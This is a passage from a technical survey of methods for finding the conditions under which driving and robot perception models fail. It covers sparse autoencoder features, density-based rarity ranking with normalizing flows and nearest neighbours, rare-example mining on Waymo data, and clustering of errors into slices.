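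A feature can also accompany failure without being related to its cause. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) ran a version of this loop on OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They recorded 500 attempts at ten tasks. For each of 2,048 features, they took the 30 attempts in which it was most active, then ranked the features by how many of those attempts succeeded. For feature 480, one did. But OpenVLA succeeds in only 12% of attempts at one task, putting two moka pots on a stove, so a feature that simply responded to moka pots would also have few successes. Comparing errors and successes within each task, or within each road type for a car, removes much of this effect. Feature 480 passes a weaker check, since its failures came from four different tasks.

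The developer then opens the images with the highest activations and tries to identify what they have in common. The images for feature 480 showed a robot almost motionless beside the object it should pick up. Often the common element is less clear. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) trained an SAE on a network that recognises aircraft types. One feature responded mostly to rear landing gear and sometimes to engines, and only on Boeing 737s. It could represent landing gear, the 737 or a mixture of the two.

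A name therefore needs a test on images that played no part in choosing it. Rogers and colleagues had a vision-language model, which can describe images in words, name each feature with a description. They measured how well each description picked out held-out clips in which the feature was active. The average AUROC, the chance that a random positive clip ranks above a random negative one, was 0.76, against 0.58 for descriptions shuffled between features. One description, of an open gripper approaching a pot, scored 0.42, worse than guessing. Features also need testing on data that wasn't used to choose them. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of false alarms about hazards on construction sites, ranks features on one part of its data and evaluates them on another.

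### The GTRS and iPAD planners

*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) is the most detailed use of SAEs on driving planners so far. It studies GTRS and iPAD, two networks that take in camera images, the car's own motion and a navigation command, and score a set of possible paths. The highest-scoring path becomes the plan. GTRS has a separate output for each part of the score, such as avoiding collisions or making progress, while iPAD focuses on the total.

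Motzkus and Bernhard attached the SAE to the layer just before the scoring, where the network has one list of activations for each path, so a feature there can describe a manoeuvre as well as the scene. They trained dictionaries of 64, 128, 256 and 1,024 features in several designs. The table shows some of the results for GTRS. "Own motion" measures how closely single features follow the car's speed, acceleration and command, with 1 as a perfect match. The driving score comes from the NAVSIM benchmark, which uses real recordings. It was measured with the SAE's reconstruction replacing the original activations. GTRS scores 0.524 without an SAE.

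| Design | Features | Active at once | Never active | Variance explained | Own motion | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 64 | 16 | 7.8% | 96.5% | 0.71 | 0.485 |
| Top-k | 128 | 32 | 8.6% | 98.1% | 0.76 | 0.418 |
| Top-k | 256 | 64 | 0% | 99.5% | 0.85 | 0.497 |
| Top-k | 1,024 | 64 | 6.9% | 99.0% | 0.80 | 0.510 |
| Top-k | 1,024 | 128 | 4.5% | 99.2% | 0.76 | 0.552 |
| Matryoshka | 1,024 | 128 | 16% | 99.6% | 0.79 | 0.524 |
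| Archetypal | 1,024 | 128 | 16.3% | 87.3% | 0.53 | 0.151 |

A Matryoshka SAE nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one, so that the earliest features capture the most general properties. An archetypal SAE builds each direction as a weighted average of training examples. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that the archetypal design did badly because NAVSIM contains many scenes from the same places, which makes an SAE more likely to memorise recordings.

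They chose the top-k dictionary with 256 features. Driving was better with larger dictionaries, but these spread information about the car's motion over more features and carried a higher risk of memorisation. A dictionary of 256 features makes sense for explaining ordinary decisions, but it suits a search for rare conditions less well, because it leaves little room for something that appears in one frame in 10,000. By comparison, Sharma's SAE had 8,192 features, and *FailSAE* (2026), a method for predicting failures, uses 49,152.

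Motzkus and Bernhard named features in four ways, which they recommend combining. They looked at the scenes that activated each feature most, and they clustered features that fire together so they could label whole groups. One cluster covered intersections and lane markings, and another covered following other traffic. They also made heatmaps by tracing a feature's influence on the score back to the pixels, and they removed inputs to see which features changed.

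Motzkus and Bernhard point out that hue, lighting and weather are difficult to show on heatmaps, which is a problem for conditions such as glare and darkness. Because a heatmap marks particular places in an image and dusk affects all of it, a developer who relies on heatmaps could dismiss a real low-light feature as noise. It is safer to compare the overall appearance of many of the feature's top images.

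When Motzkus and Bernhard removed iPAD's rear camera, no feature's activation changed. They also found no measurable gradient from the output to that camera, so small changes to its image had no measurable effect on the plan. The training data apparently never made the rear view useful, and Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that other models trained on NAVSIM have the same gap.

The researchers also found a questionable shortcut in GTRS. Features for a car close ahead influenced the score for obeying traffic lights, presumably because cars often queue at lights. A red light with no car in front is therefore worth testing, but they don't report how GTRS handles one.

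Finally, they set feature 177 and two features closely correlated with it to zero in every scene. Feature 177 had a negative influence on several parts of the score.

| NAVSIM measure | With SAE | Three features at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
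| Safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The new overall score also beats the untouched model's 0.524. The planner became more cautious, giving up progress for safety. However, the gain is hard to interpret because the score is sensitive to small changes in this layer. Inserting the largest top-k dictionary without any suppression raised the score to 0.552, and the five top-k dictionaries ranged from 0.418 to 0.552. Motzkus and Bernhard don't report what happens when they zero three random features. They also don't say what the three suppressed features respond to, so the experiment improved the planner without identifying a condition it handles badly.

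### Changing a feature to test its role

Part of the difficulty is that replacing activations with a reconstruction already changes the model's behaviour. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, avoid this by adding the reconstruction error back after the edit. The edited activations are

h′ = ĥ′ + (h − ĥ),

where ĥ′ is the reconstruction after the change to the feature. Because the decoder only multiplies and adds, this equals the original activations plus the change in the feature times its direction. If the feature stays the same, so does the model's output.

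Stevens and colleagues used the method on CLIP and on DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model trained on images without text. In a photo of a blue jay, they reduced a feature that seemed to stand for blue feathers. A classifier built on CLIP then predicted "Clark's nutcracker", a similar bird without the blue. In a beach scene, they suppressed a "sand" feature at every position. A classifier built on DINOv2 relabelled the sand as ground and water, and its labels for the rest of the picture barely changed. Suppressing a "car" feature in another scene also removed a van, which suggests the name "car" was too narrow.

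These are chosen examples, with no count of how often such edits work. They show that the output depends on the feature, which top images can't show, but they don't prove that the feature represents what it is named for. A more direct test is to edit the picture itself, as a Purdue University driving study did.

Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, tried similar edits on driving world models, networks that predict both how a scene will develop and what the car should do. In two scenes where SimWAM's planned path hit a truck, changing one group of directions prevented the collision. In one scene they added to a group associated with the rears of cars, and in the other they removed a group associated with roads. Both edits worked with three random seeds, but each test covered a single four-second plan. The researchers chose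 the edits after an exploratory search, and the edits were 10.3 and 2.5 times the overall size of the original activations. Changes that large can push a network far outside its normal range, so the result is weak evidence about what the groups do in ordinary driving.

The same study is more informative about whether features match what is in the scene. Tao and colleagues compared seven kinds of dictionary on three world models, using labelled images of cars, large vehicles, roads and traffic lights. For each object, they picked the single feature, or group of directions, that located it best. The best dictionary's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.35. These four objects are among the most common in road scenes, and rarer ones are unlikely to have cleaner features.

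### Known and unknown concepts

Results like these have added to a dispute over whether SAEs are worth the effort. Much of the criticism comes from research on language models. Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than those trained directly on the model's activations, even when examples were scarce or badly labelled. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found four simpler methods that detected them better than an SAE. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then lowered the priority of SAE research.

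In *Position*, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept these results but argue that they concern known concepts, because someone specified the concept in advance in each task. An SAE is at a disadvantage in such tasks because its reconstruction contains less information than the original activations. A developer who wants to detect tyres in the lane should therefore train a linear probe. But a probe can't produce a list of candidates when nobody knows what to look for, and Peng and colleagues think SAEs are useful for this. They count a concept as unknown if nobody could have specified it as the answer beforehand, even if it is familiar once found. Low sun could be unknown in this sense.

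In their main example, Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on embeddings of news headlines, selected the features that predicted how much readers engaged with a headline, and had a language model name them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE. Replacing reader engagement with a perception model's errors gives the discovery loop for failure conditions. In the robot-arm results, SAE features predicted failure about as well as raw activations did, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.80, so the SAE's advantage was that it gave Rogers and colleagues individual features to look at.

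The distinction is useful, but it relies more on the features' names, which are unreliable for vision. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested 27 combinations of SAE design, vision model and image collection. A language model read captions of image patches, guessed what a feature responded to, and used the guess to predict the feature's activations on other images. Every SAE explained at least 89% of the variance in the activations, yet the average correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Top-k SAEs did worst, at 0.16 or less. Captions lose visual detail, so these correlations may understate how interpretable the features are. But other published measures of interpretability mostly disagreed with this one and with each other, so there is no reliable score for choosing an SAE.

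Good reconstruction can also be a misleading sign of good features. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that in some networks, a few extreme activations put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE can then explain 99.96% of the variance overall while missing a third of the variance in all the other directions, where a rare condition might be. In these networks, on average 47 of the 50 most important features had no match when they retrained the SAE. Removing the dominant direction before training made most of the top features reproducible. A developer can easily check for this problem by training two SAEs and comparing their features.

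Peng and colleagues offer a good but partial answer to unreliable features. Once a feature has pointed to low sun, the developer can label images for low sun directly and measure the failure rate without using the feature again. A misleading feature then wastes some reviewing time. However, this check can't find conditions that the SAE missed.

### Conditions the model does not represent

An SAE can only find features in what the activations contain. If the perception model discards the difference between a white truck and the sky, its activations for the two are alike and no SAE can separate them. The search would therefore work worst for failures with the simplest cause, which is that the model doesn't represent the condition. For example, an SAE trained on iPAD's activations can't have a feature for a car approaching from behind if only the rear camera shows it.

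Such failures may be detectable indirectly. A truck that the model represents as sky would activate a "sky" feature, and a reviewer who saw a truck among the feature's top images would learn that the model confuses the two. But if the feature fires on 100,000 images of real sky, where the model is usually right, and on 50 trucks, the trucks barely change its failure rate, so the feature would never reach the top of the list. Looking only at errors in which "sky" fires low in the image, where there should be road, might reveal the trucks.

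A condition can also be present in the activations but missing from the SAE's dictionary. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that every SAE design finds only concepts arranged in certain ways. A top-k SAE works best when each concept points in its own direction and needs about the same number of features. If mild and blinding glare share a direction and differ only in strength, the same feature fires for both. Its firing rate would then not distinguish the dangerous cases from the mild ones, though it might still activate more strongly on errors. Another design may find concepts that the first one missed, but it can't recover information that the perception model has discarded.

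Taking the features from a different model answers the objection better. The developer trains an SAE on a general-purpose vision model, runs that model on the same images, and compares how often each feature fires on images the driving model gets wrong and on those it gets right. The rest of the loop is unchanged. The driving model doesn't need to represent the condition, because it is used only to identify the errors. Glare is a good candidate for this method because a general-purpose model can have a feature for overexposed pictures.

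The choice of model matters because general-purpose models have gaps too. Stevens and colleagues found a feature in CLIP that responded to accidents, including car crashes, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes. They found no equivalent in DINOv2, which had separate features for visual details such as crumpled metal. They attribute the difference to CLIP's training on text. By the same logic, CLIP could be weak on conditions that captions rarely mention, such as blank walls. Running the loop with both models would cover more conditions than using either alone.

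Stevens and colleagues shrink each image until its shorter side is 256 pixels, which can hide small obstacles. A tyre 16 pixels wide in a 1920 by 1080 frame becomes less than 4 pixels wide and may not affect any feature. Cutting the frame into overlapping tiles avoids this problem but takes more computation.

Features from another model are also weaker evidence of what causes a failure. If the driving model often fails when CLIP's "wet road" feature fires, the cause may be reflections, darkness or spray from other cars.

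### Keeping the rare features

Even with a suitable model, the dictionary may have no entry for a rare condition because training favors common features. In the two-unit example, a glare direction reduced the loss from 10.24 to 0.05 on one image. If glare occurs in one example in 10,000, this lowers the average loss by about 0.001. A feature that occurs in one example in ten and lowers the loss there by only 0.02 lowers the average by 0.002, about twice as much. When the dictionary has limited space, its entries can go to features such as shades of tarmac, leaving none for glare.

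Training on a random sample of activations makes this problem worse. A million frames with 2,040 positions each contain about 2 billion lists of activations, one per position. Suppose an obstacle fills one position in 100 of these frames. If the developer trains on a random 100 million lists, the number that Stevens and colleagues used, only about five will come from the obstacle. The developer can instead include every list from the frames where the perception model was wrong and a random sample from the other frames.

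Even if training produces a feature for the condition, the developer may discard it. Researchers commonly drop features that fire very rarely, because many are noise or have memorised one recording. Ahmed and colleagues name a feature only if it has fired a minimum number of times. Sharma ranks features by their average activation over their 50 strongest patches and inspects the top 100. The features he describes in detail average between about 0.6 and 0.7. A feature that reached 0.8 on five patches and was zero everywhere else would average 0.08 and never appear on the list. These rules do no harm when the aim is to explain typical behaviour, but in a search for edge cases they remove the features the developer is looking for.

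Whether a frequency cut-off deletes a rare feature depends on what the developer counts. The obstacle that appears in 100 of a million frames has a feature that fires in 0.01% of frames but at only 0.000005% of positions. A cut-off of 0.001% would keep the feature if applied to frames but delete it if applied to positions. Counting separate clips is better still. Ahmed and colleagues also require that a feature's firings on held-out data come from several recordings, with no single recording supplying too many. This rule removes features for memorised scenes without removing features merely for being rare. By the earlier calculation, a feature that fires in only five independent clips is worth reviewing if all five are errors, and a reviewer can watch them in a few minutes.

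## Ranking images by rarity in feature space

Comparing features with errors requires labels, because the developer has to know which outputs were wrong. Most fleet recordings have no labels, but a developer can still search them by measuring how densely the training data fill each part of the embedding space, then looking at the new images that fall in sparse parts. The developer doesn't have to name a condition first. This search finds rare images, which the model may handle well, so it relies on models failing more often where they had few training examples.

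### Distance to the nearest training images

A simple measure of sparsity is the distance from a new embedding to its k-th nearest neighbour in the training set. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) sets out the standard version. It scales every embedding h to length 1, z = h/|h|, and computes

s = |z − z₍ₖ₎|,

where z is the new embedding and z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest one from training. A high score means that few training images are nearby.

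Suppose each embedding has only two numbers and the training set has five objects. Four are ordinary cars, at (1, 0), (0.96, 0.28), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and one is a cement mixer, at (−0.8, 0.6). We then get two new objects.

| New object | Nearest | Second nearest | Third nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at (0.96, −0.28) | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| B, at (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.28 | 1.20 | 1.41 |

With k = 1, the two objects are equally rare because B has the lone cement mixer beside it, but with k = 2, B is clearly rarer.

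A developer can also use the training data to set a threshold, as *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes. The developer computes the same distance for every training item, sorts the results and picks the value that only a chosen share exceeds. In the example, the second-nearest distances are 0.36, 0.36, 0.63, 0.63 and 1.60. The threshold is 0.63 if one item in five may exceed it, so B counts as unusual and A does not.

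Video can make a rare thing look common because one recording contains many nearly identical frames. A 20-second clip of a bear at ten frames a second contains 200 of them, so with k = 50, a new image of a bear would have 50 close neighbours, all from that clip. *Local Manifold Attention for Recovery and Generation of Rare 3D Human Poses* (2026) avoids this problem for unusual body poses by counting only the closest pose from each recording. It then combines the average distances to the nearest 4, 8 and 16 recordings. The same correction would work for driving clips.

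*Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) computes the neighbour distance at every position in a segmentation network, a model that assigns a class to each pixel. This suits small obstacles better than one score per image.

### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow estimates density without storing and searching all the training embeddings. It is a network that learns a reversible mapping f from embeddings to a cloud of points with a known shape, usually a standard normal distribution. The density of the training data at an embedding x then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

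log p(x) = log q(f(x)) + log |det(∂f/∂x)|.

Here p(x) is the estimated density at x, and q is the density of the normal distribution. The Jacobian, ∂f/∂x, is a table of how much each output of f changes when each input changes slightly. Its determinant, det, is the factor by which f expands or shrinks a small volume around x. The formula includes this factor because stretching a region spreads the same images over more space.

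Suppose a one-dimensional feature follows a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. The right mapping is f(x) = (x − 10)/2, which halves distances, so the factor is 1/2. At x = 10, the density is 0.399 × 1/2 ≈ 0.2. At x = 16, f(x) is 3 and the density is 0.0044 × 1/2 = 0.0022, about 90 times lower.

Real embeddings have more complicated shapes, so a flow stacks many simple reversible steps. A common step splits x into two halves, x₁ and x₂, leaves x₁ unchanged and replaces x₂ with x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁), where s and t are small networks. Because x₁ stays the same, the program can recompute s(x₁) and t(x₁) and undo the step. The logarithm of the volume factor is the sum of the outputs of s. Training adjusts the networks to maximise the average log p(x) over the training embeddings.

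Normalizing flows trained directly on pixels are bad at finding unusual images because they mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate. They work better on embeddings, but Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) found in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* that too much training makes detection worse. Their flow separated photos of animals and vehicles from photos of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.96 early in training, but only 0.84 after a very long run. They scale embeddings to length 1 before training and stop after one pass through the data.

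A better fit to the training data can therefore make a worse detector. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found the same with a simpler density model. The more they degraded its fit, the better it detected unfamiliar images. They argue that whether an image came from another source depends on how probable it is under that source as well as under the training data, and a density model estimates only the second probability. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a study of failure detection in robots, reports that the quality of its flow depended strongly on the training run. A developer could train several flows and check whether they rank the same images as rarest.

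### Rare example mining at Waymo

Jiang, Najibi and colleagues at Waymo first used flows to search driving data in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022). They wanted to find rare members of a familiar class, such as flatbed trailers among vehicles. Their detector used lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, but the method needs only a detector with a grid of activations, so it can also be used with cameras.

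They trained the detector on a random 10% of the training recordings in the Waymo Open Dataset and treated the other 90% as unlabelled. For each object the detector found, they cut out the part of its last activation grid inside the predicted box and took each unit's maximum. They reduced these maxima to ten numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and scaled each number to the same spread. A flow then estimated the probability density p(x) of each object's ten scaled numbers, and they used r = −log p(x) as the object's rareness score.

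Jiang and colleagues separate rare objects from hard ones. A van that is far away or mostly hidden is hard because the sensor recorded too little of it, and more examples will not add the missing evidence. A rare object is one the model could learn if it had examples. Many search methods do not separate the two. One trains five detectors from different random starting points and selects the objects on which their confidence scores vary most. Jiang and colleagues improved it by keeping only objects that had more than 200 laser points and were less than 50 metres away.

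They then chose 1,268 tracks for people to label, about 3% of those in the unlabelled recordings. A track is one object followed through a recording. As a rough check on rarity, they counted vehicles longer than 7 metres, which make up less than 4% of the total.

| Selection method | Large vehicles among the chosen tracks |
|---|---|
| Random | 2.6% |
| Disagreement of five detectors | 13.7% |
| Disagreement, hard objects removed | 24.6% |
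| Flow density | 30.6% |
| Flow density, hard objects removed | 31.9% |

Next, they retrained the detector and measured its average precision, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall. The baseline, which used a stronger model's automatic labels for the 90%, scored 43.6 on large vehicles. Adding human labels for the tracks chosen by the last method in the table raised the score by 31%, to 57.1. A detector trained entirely on human labels scored 60.2, and doubling the number of chosen tracks matched that score.

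In a comparison without the stronger model's labels, choosing tracks by flow density led to a score of 48.3 on large vehicles, while random choice led to 35.5. Surprisingly, choosing tracks by the detector's actual mistakes and least confident detections led to a lower score than random choice, 34.1, even with the correct answers available. The mistakes were mostly on hard objects, and labelling more of those did not help. Choosing what to label by rarity can therefore work better than choosing by error.

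Picking the objects with the largest predicted boxes did slightly better on large vehicles, at 49.8, but worse on vehicles overall (86.5 against 88.2). Anyone who already suspects that large vehicles are the problem doesn't need a flow. A flow should be more useful for finding rare objects that nobody thought to name, but this measure doesn't capture that directly.

For a more direct measure, the researchers tested detectors on the 5% of pedestrians that the flow ranked as rarest. A detector trained on all the human labels scored 75.7 on pedestrians overall but only 11.1 on these. When a tenth of the recordings were labelled, plus a further 10% of pedestrian tracks, the score on the rarest pedestrians was 6.0 if rare example mining chose the tracks and 3.8 if they were chosen at random. The gap between 75.7 and 11.1 fits the idea that models fail on rare inputs, but wrong labels may explain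 part of it, because the flow also ranks them as rare and a detector loses points for disagreeing with them.

### Rare words instead of rare embeddings

*VLMine* (Ye, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) measures rarity by word counts instead of density. The group, mostly from the self-driving company Cruise, had a vision-language model describe the unusual vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in each camera image. A language model reduced each description to keywords such as "cement truck". The group then counted how many images had each keyword and ranked images by their least common one. They used the lowest count instead of the average because most keywords in a street scene refer to ordinary things, so a rare keyword would have little effect on the average.

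They tested the method on the Waymo Open Dataset with the same 10% start and 3% budget. The table gives average precision after retraining.

| Selection method | All vehicles | Vehicles 8 m or longer | All pedestrians | Pedestrians 1.4 m or shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-detector baseline | 62.5 | 27.1 | 66.4 | 15.2 |
| VLMine | 63.0 | 38.0 | 65.2 | 18.7 |
| Both combined | 62.9 | 39.3 | 65.4 | 21.6 |

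Ye and colleagues call the baseline in this table D-REM, which is Jiang and colleagues' name for the flow method, but they describe it as an uncertainty score from five detectors. If that description is right, the results show that keywords beat detector disagreement on large vehicles, but not whether they beat density.

The combined method uses both scores without weighing one against the other. It selects every image for which no other image scores at least as high on both and higher on one. It then removes those images and repeats the process. The method helped because keywords and detector disagreement tend to pick out different images.

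The vision-language model also made mistakes, such as identifying a yellow wall as a yellow truck. It tended to add a dog to busy street scenes, but this did little harm because it happened so often that "dog" became a common keyword. A bigger limitation for many edge cases is that the program discards keywords unrelated to vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. It would discard "glare" and "blank wall", so a developer looking for such conditions would have to change the filter.

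Later work mostly refines the counting. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) gives each scene element e a rarity

r(e) = log((N + α)/(nₑ + α)),

where N is the number of images, nₑ is the number that contain e, and α is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a million images and α = 1, an element found in ten of them scores 11.4, and one found in half of them scores 0.69. A crowded street with 17 common elements would outrank the rare one if the program simply added the scores, so the method also corrects for the length of the list. *TaCarla* (2026) averages a similar score over the words of a scene's description. *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* (2025) works with individual objects and selects scenes that contain an uncommon one.

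### Fog and lost cargo in the same picture

Schmidt and colleagues define a corner case by its near-zero density in the training data. Because a single density per image suits fog but not a crate on the road, they divide corner cases into two types. In a covariate corner case, such as fog, the whole image is unlike the training images, though the things in it are familiar. A semantic corner case, such as the crate, is something new in part of an otherwise familiar image.

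Their framework has a detector for each type. For new objects, it uses the pixel-by-pixel uncertainty of two segmentation networks, U3HS and Prior2Former. For changes to the whole image, it averages an encoder's activations over all positions and estimates how dense the training data is around the result. It does this using either the distance to the 50th nearest neighbour or a Gaussian mixture, which models the training data as a sum of bell-shaped distributions. Averaging the pixel uncertainties to detect these changes was worse than chance on most datasets, with an AUROC below 0.5.

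With Cityscapes as the training data, both density scores had an AUROC above 0.99 on ACDC (real fog, rain, snow and night), on Indian streets and on another German dataset. These datasets also differ from Cityscapes in camera and location, so the scores may reflect more than weather. In a stricter test that added synthetic fog to Cityscapes images, the AUROC was about 0.85.

The researchers tested both types together by adding synthetic fog to Lost and Found, a dataset of small hazards on the road. The table shows how well the Gaussian mixture detected the fog and how well the two networks found the hazards.

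| Fog strength | Fog on Cityscapes (AUROC) | Fog on Lost and Found (AUROC) | Hazards, Prior2Former (average precision) | Hazards, U3HS (average precision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 66.6 | 55.8 |
| 0.005 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 67.6 | 51.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 68.2 | 49.6 |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 69.6 | 50.1 |

Fog barely affected Prior2Former's ability to find the hazards, while U3HS lost several points. Light fog was hard to detect, especially on Lost and Found, but Schmidt and colleagues argue that this matters little because light fog also does little harm to performance. On Cityscapes, Prior2Former's segmentation score fell from 75.8 in the lightest fog to 68.5 in the thickest. But thicker fog both lowers the segmentation score and raises the rarity score, so comparing three fog levels can't show whether the rarity score identifies the images with the most errors within a level.

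### What crowds the top of the list

Even a good density estimate puts many useless images near the top of the ranking. Jiang and colleagues found wrongly labelled boxes among the rarest objects in their dataset, including what appeared to be traffic cones labelled as vehicles, and boxes around parts of vehicles, such as a loading ramp. Finding these errors lets a developer correct the labels, but they aren't driving conditions. False detections can also have odd embeddings, so in Jiang and colleagues' procedure a person first confirms that the object exists.

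Sensor faults also rank high. Schmidt and colleagues pasted white boxes onto images to imitate dead pixels, and the density score detected larger boxes more reliably. The smallest box it detected reliably covered 0.7% of the image, which in a 1920 by 1080 frame is a square about 120 pixels wide. Automatically deleting such images could also remove the glare images the developer is looking for, because the sun in the lens also produces a patch of saturated pixels.

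Other finds are real and rare but make no difference to the vehicle. *nuReasoning* (2026) describes how Motional filtered these out when selecting clips for its dataset. A vision-language model rates clips from 1 to 10, and an unusual element counts only if it clearly changes what the car does, such as by making it brake or swerve. Something noteworthy that doesn't affect the driving gets a 3 or 4. This removes an odd statue beside the road, but it would also remove an obstacle that the car should have braked for and didn't.

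*AXE* (2026), an entry in a driving challenge, combines rarity with known failures. It selected 1,400 training clips from a pool of 10,000, partly by how far each clip's embedding was from the existing training data and partly by how close it was to scenes where the driving model had failed.

### Failures that look familiar

A rarity ranking will not return errors on common inputs, which may be most of a model's errors. Suppose 1% of images are rare, and the model fails on 20% of those and 4% of the rest. It is five times as likely to fail on a rare image, but rare images account for less than 5% of its errors.

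In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) tested whether segmentation networks perform better on more familiar images. They ran networks trained on Cityscapes on images of Indian streets and used a normalizing flow to rank the images by familiarity. Familiar images were easier, but keeping only the most familiar quarter raised one network's score only from 43.6 to 49.4.

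*Reading the Room* (2026) found a clearer separation between confusion and novelty in a world model. A probe trained to detect the model's confusion had an AUROC of 0.72 on one test, compared with 0.55 for a score based on disagreement among five models. In detecting novelty, the disagreement score had an AUROC of 0.97, while the probe's was 0.49, no better than guessing.

A rare image can also have an embedding close to those of common images. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so the dogs' embeddings lay among those of the cats. A standard distance score separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Similarly, if a perception model represented a white truck as sky, the truck's embedding would fall in one of the densest regions of the feature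 space.

Compressing the embeddings can hide a rare property even if the model represents it. Suppose one object in 10,000 has a property that shifts its embedding by 10 units along a direction that no other property affects. Across all objects, this adds a variance of about 10² × 1/10,000 = 0.01. If ordinary properties have a variance of 1, principal component analysis will keep their directions and drop the rare property's. Keeping every direction also causes problems, because irrelevant variation obscures the useful part. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions, the AUROC of a distance score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average, but they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to choose those directions. Directions that were best for one kind of image made the score worse for others.

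The choice of model matters at least as much. Keser and colleagues fitted flows to the embeddings of several general-purpose models. They set each threshold so that 95% of normal images passed, then counted how many unusual images also passed.

| Model | Lens flare missed | Light synthetic fog missed | Real rain missed | Lost and Found hazards missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 35% | 48% | 25% | 34% |
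| DINOv2 (ViT-G/14) | 80% | 83% | 58% | 46% |
| Grounding DINO (SwinB) | 5% | 36% | 35% | 16% |

The flare was synthetic, so the 5% may not hold for flare from a real low sun. But a developer who had used only DINOv2 would have missed four out of five images with flare, and could not have known this from the ranking. An easy safeguard is to add a few known examples of glare, fog and plain walls to the collection and check how high they rank.

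## Grouping errors by what they have in common

A developer who has labels can start from the errors instead of from rare images, which can catch failures on inputs that look familiar. The labels may come from people or, for distances, from a second sensor. Suppose a detector misses 500 of 10,000 labelled vehicles. Someone who goes through the 500 pictures in random order rarely learns much, because several causes are mixed together and most of the pictures show ordinary streets. Since about 2020, researchers have written programs that sort such errors into groups, so that a person can work out what the errors in each group have in common.

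### What counts as an error slice

Let ℓ(u) be the model's error on an input u, for example 1 for a missed vehicle and 0 for a detected one. Following Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, a group S is an error slice if

E[ℓ(u) | u in S] > E[ℓ(u) | u not in S] + ε,

where E is the expected value and ε is a margin that the developer chooses. If the detector misses 5% of vehicles outside the group and ε is 10 percentage points, the group qualifies when the detector misses more than 15% of the vehicles in it.

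The expected value covers every input of that kind that the system could receive, not only the ones in the dataset, so a group of 20 images on which the system did badly by chance isn't a slice. The group must also be coherent, meaning that its members share a property a person can recognise. Otherwise the 500 missed vehicles would form a slice with an error rate of 100%, and the developer would learn nothing from it.

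### Clusters of driver-monitoring errors

Fahmy and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg developed an early method, HUDD, for safety engineers in the car industry, who have to identify the situations in which a system might be unsafe (*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, 2020). HUDD uses only the images that a network got wrong. For each image, it works backwards from the output and gives every unit a relevance score for its contribution to the answer. The scores for one layer form a heatmap. HUDD relies on the idea that errors with the same cause should have similar heatmaps (*Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, 2022).

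HUDD measures the distance between every pair of heatmaps, then builds clusters by repeatedly merging the closest groups. It does this for every layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters, according to *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023).

Computing relevance scores requires access to the network's internals, which a company that buys a finished network may not have. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) therefore replaces the heatmaps with embeddings from VGG16, a general-purpose image network. Its method, SAFE, reduces each embedding from 512 numbers to 256 and clusters the results with DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions and discards isolated points as noise.

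SAFE was tested on six networks, including one that classifies the position of a driver's head. This network misclassified 1,580 of 2,825 test images, and SAFE sorted the errors into 20 clusters. In one cluster, an eye was hidden. Other clusters showed heads turned to angles near the border between two classes, and the training images lacked such angles. An engineer who looks at five images per cluster needs to see only 100 of the 1,580.

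Four of the networks used simulated images, so the researchers knew the exact lighting, head angle and other settings. Typically, in at least 90% of SAFE's clusters, some setting varied at least 90% less within the cluster than across all the errors. For HUDD, the share of such clusters ranged from 29% to 93%. This shows that the clusters are coherent, but any group of similar images would share some setting, whether or not that setting caused the errors.

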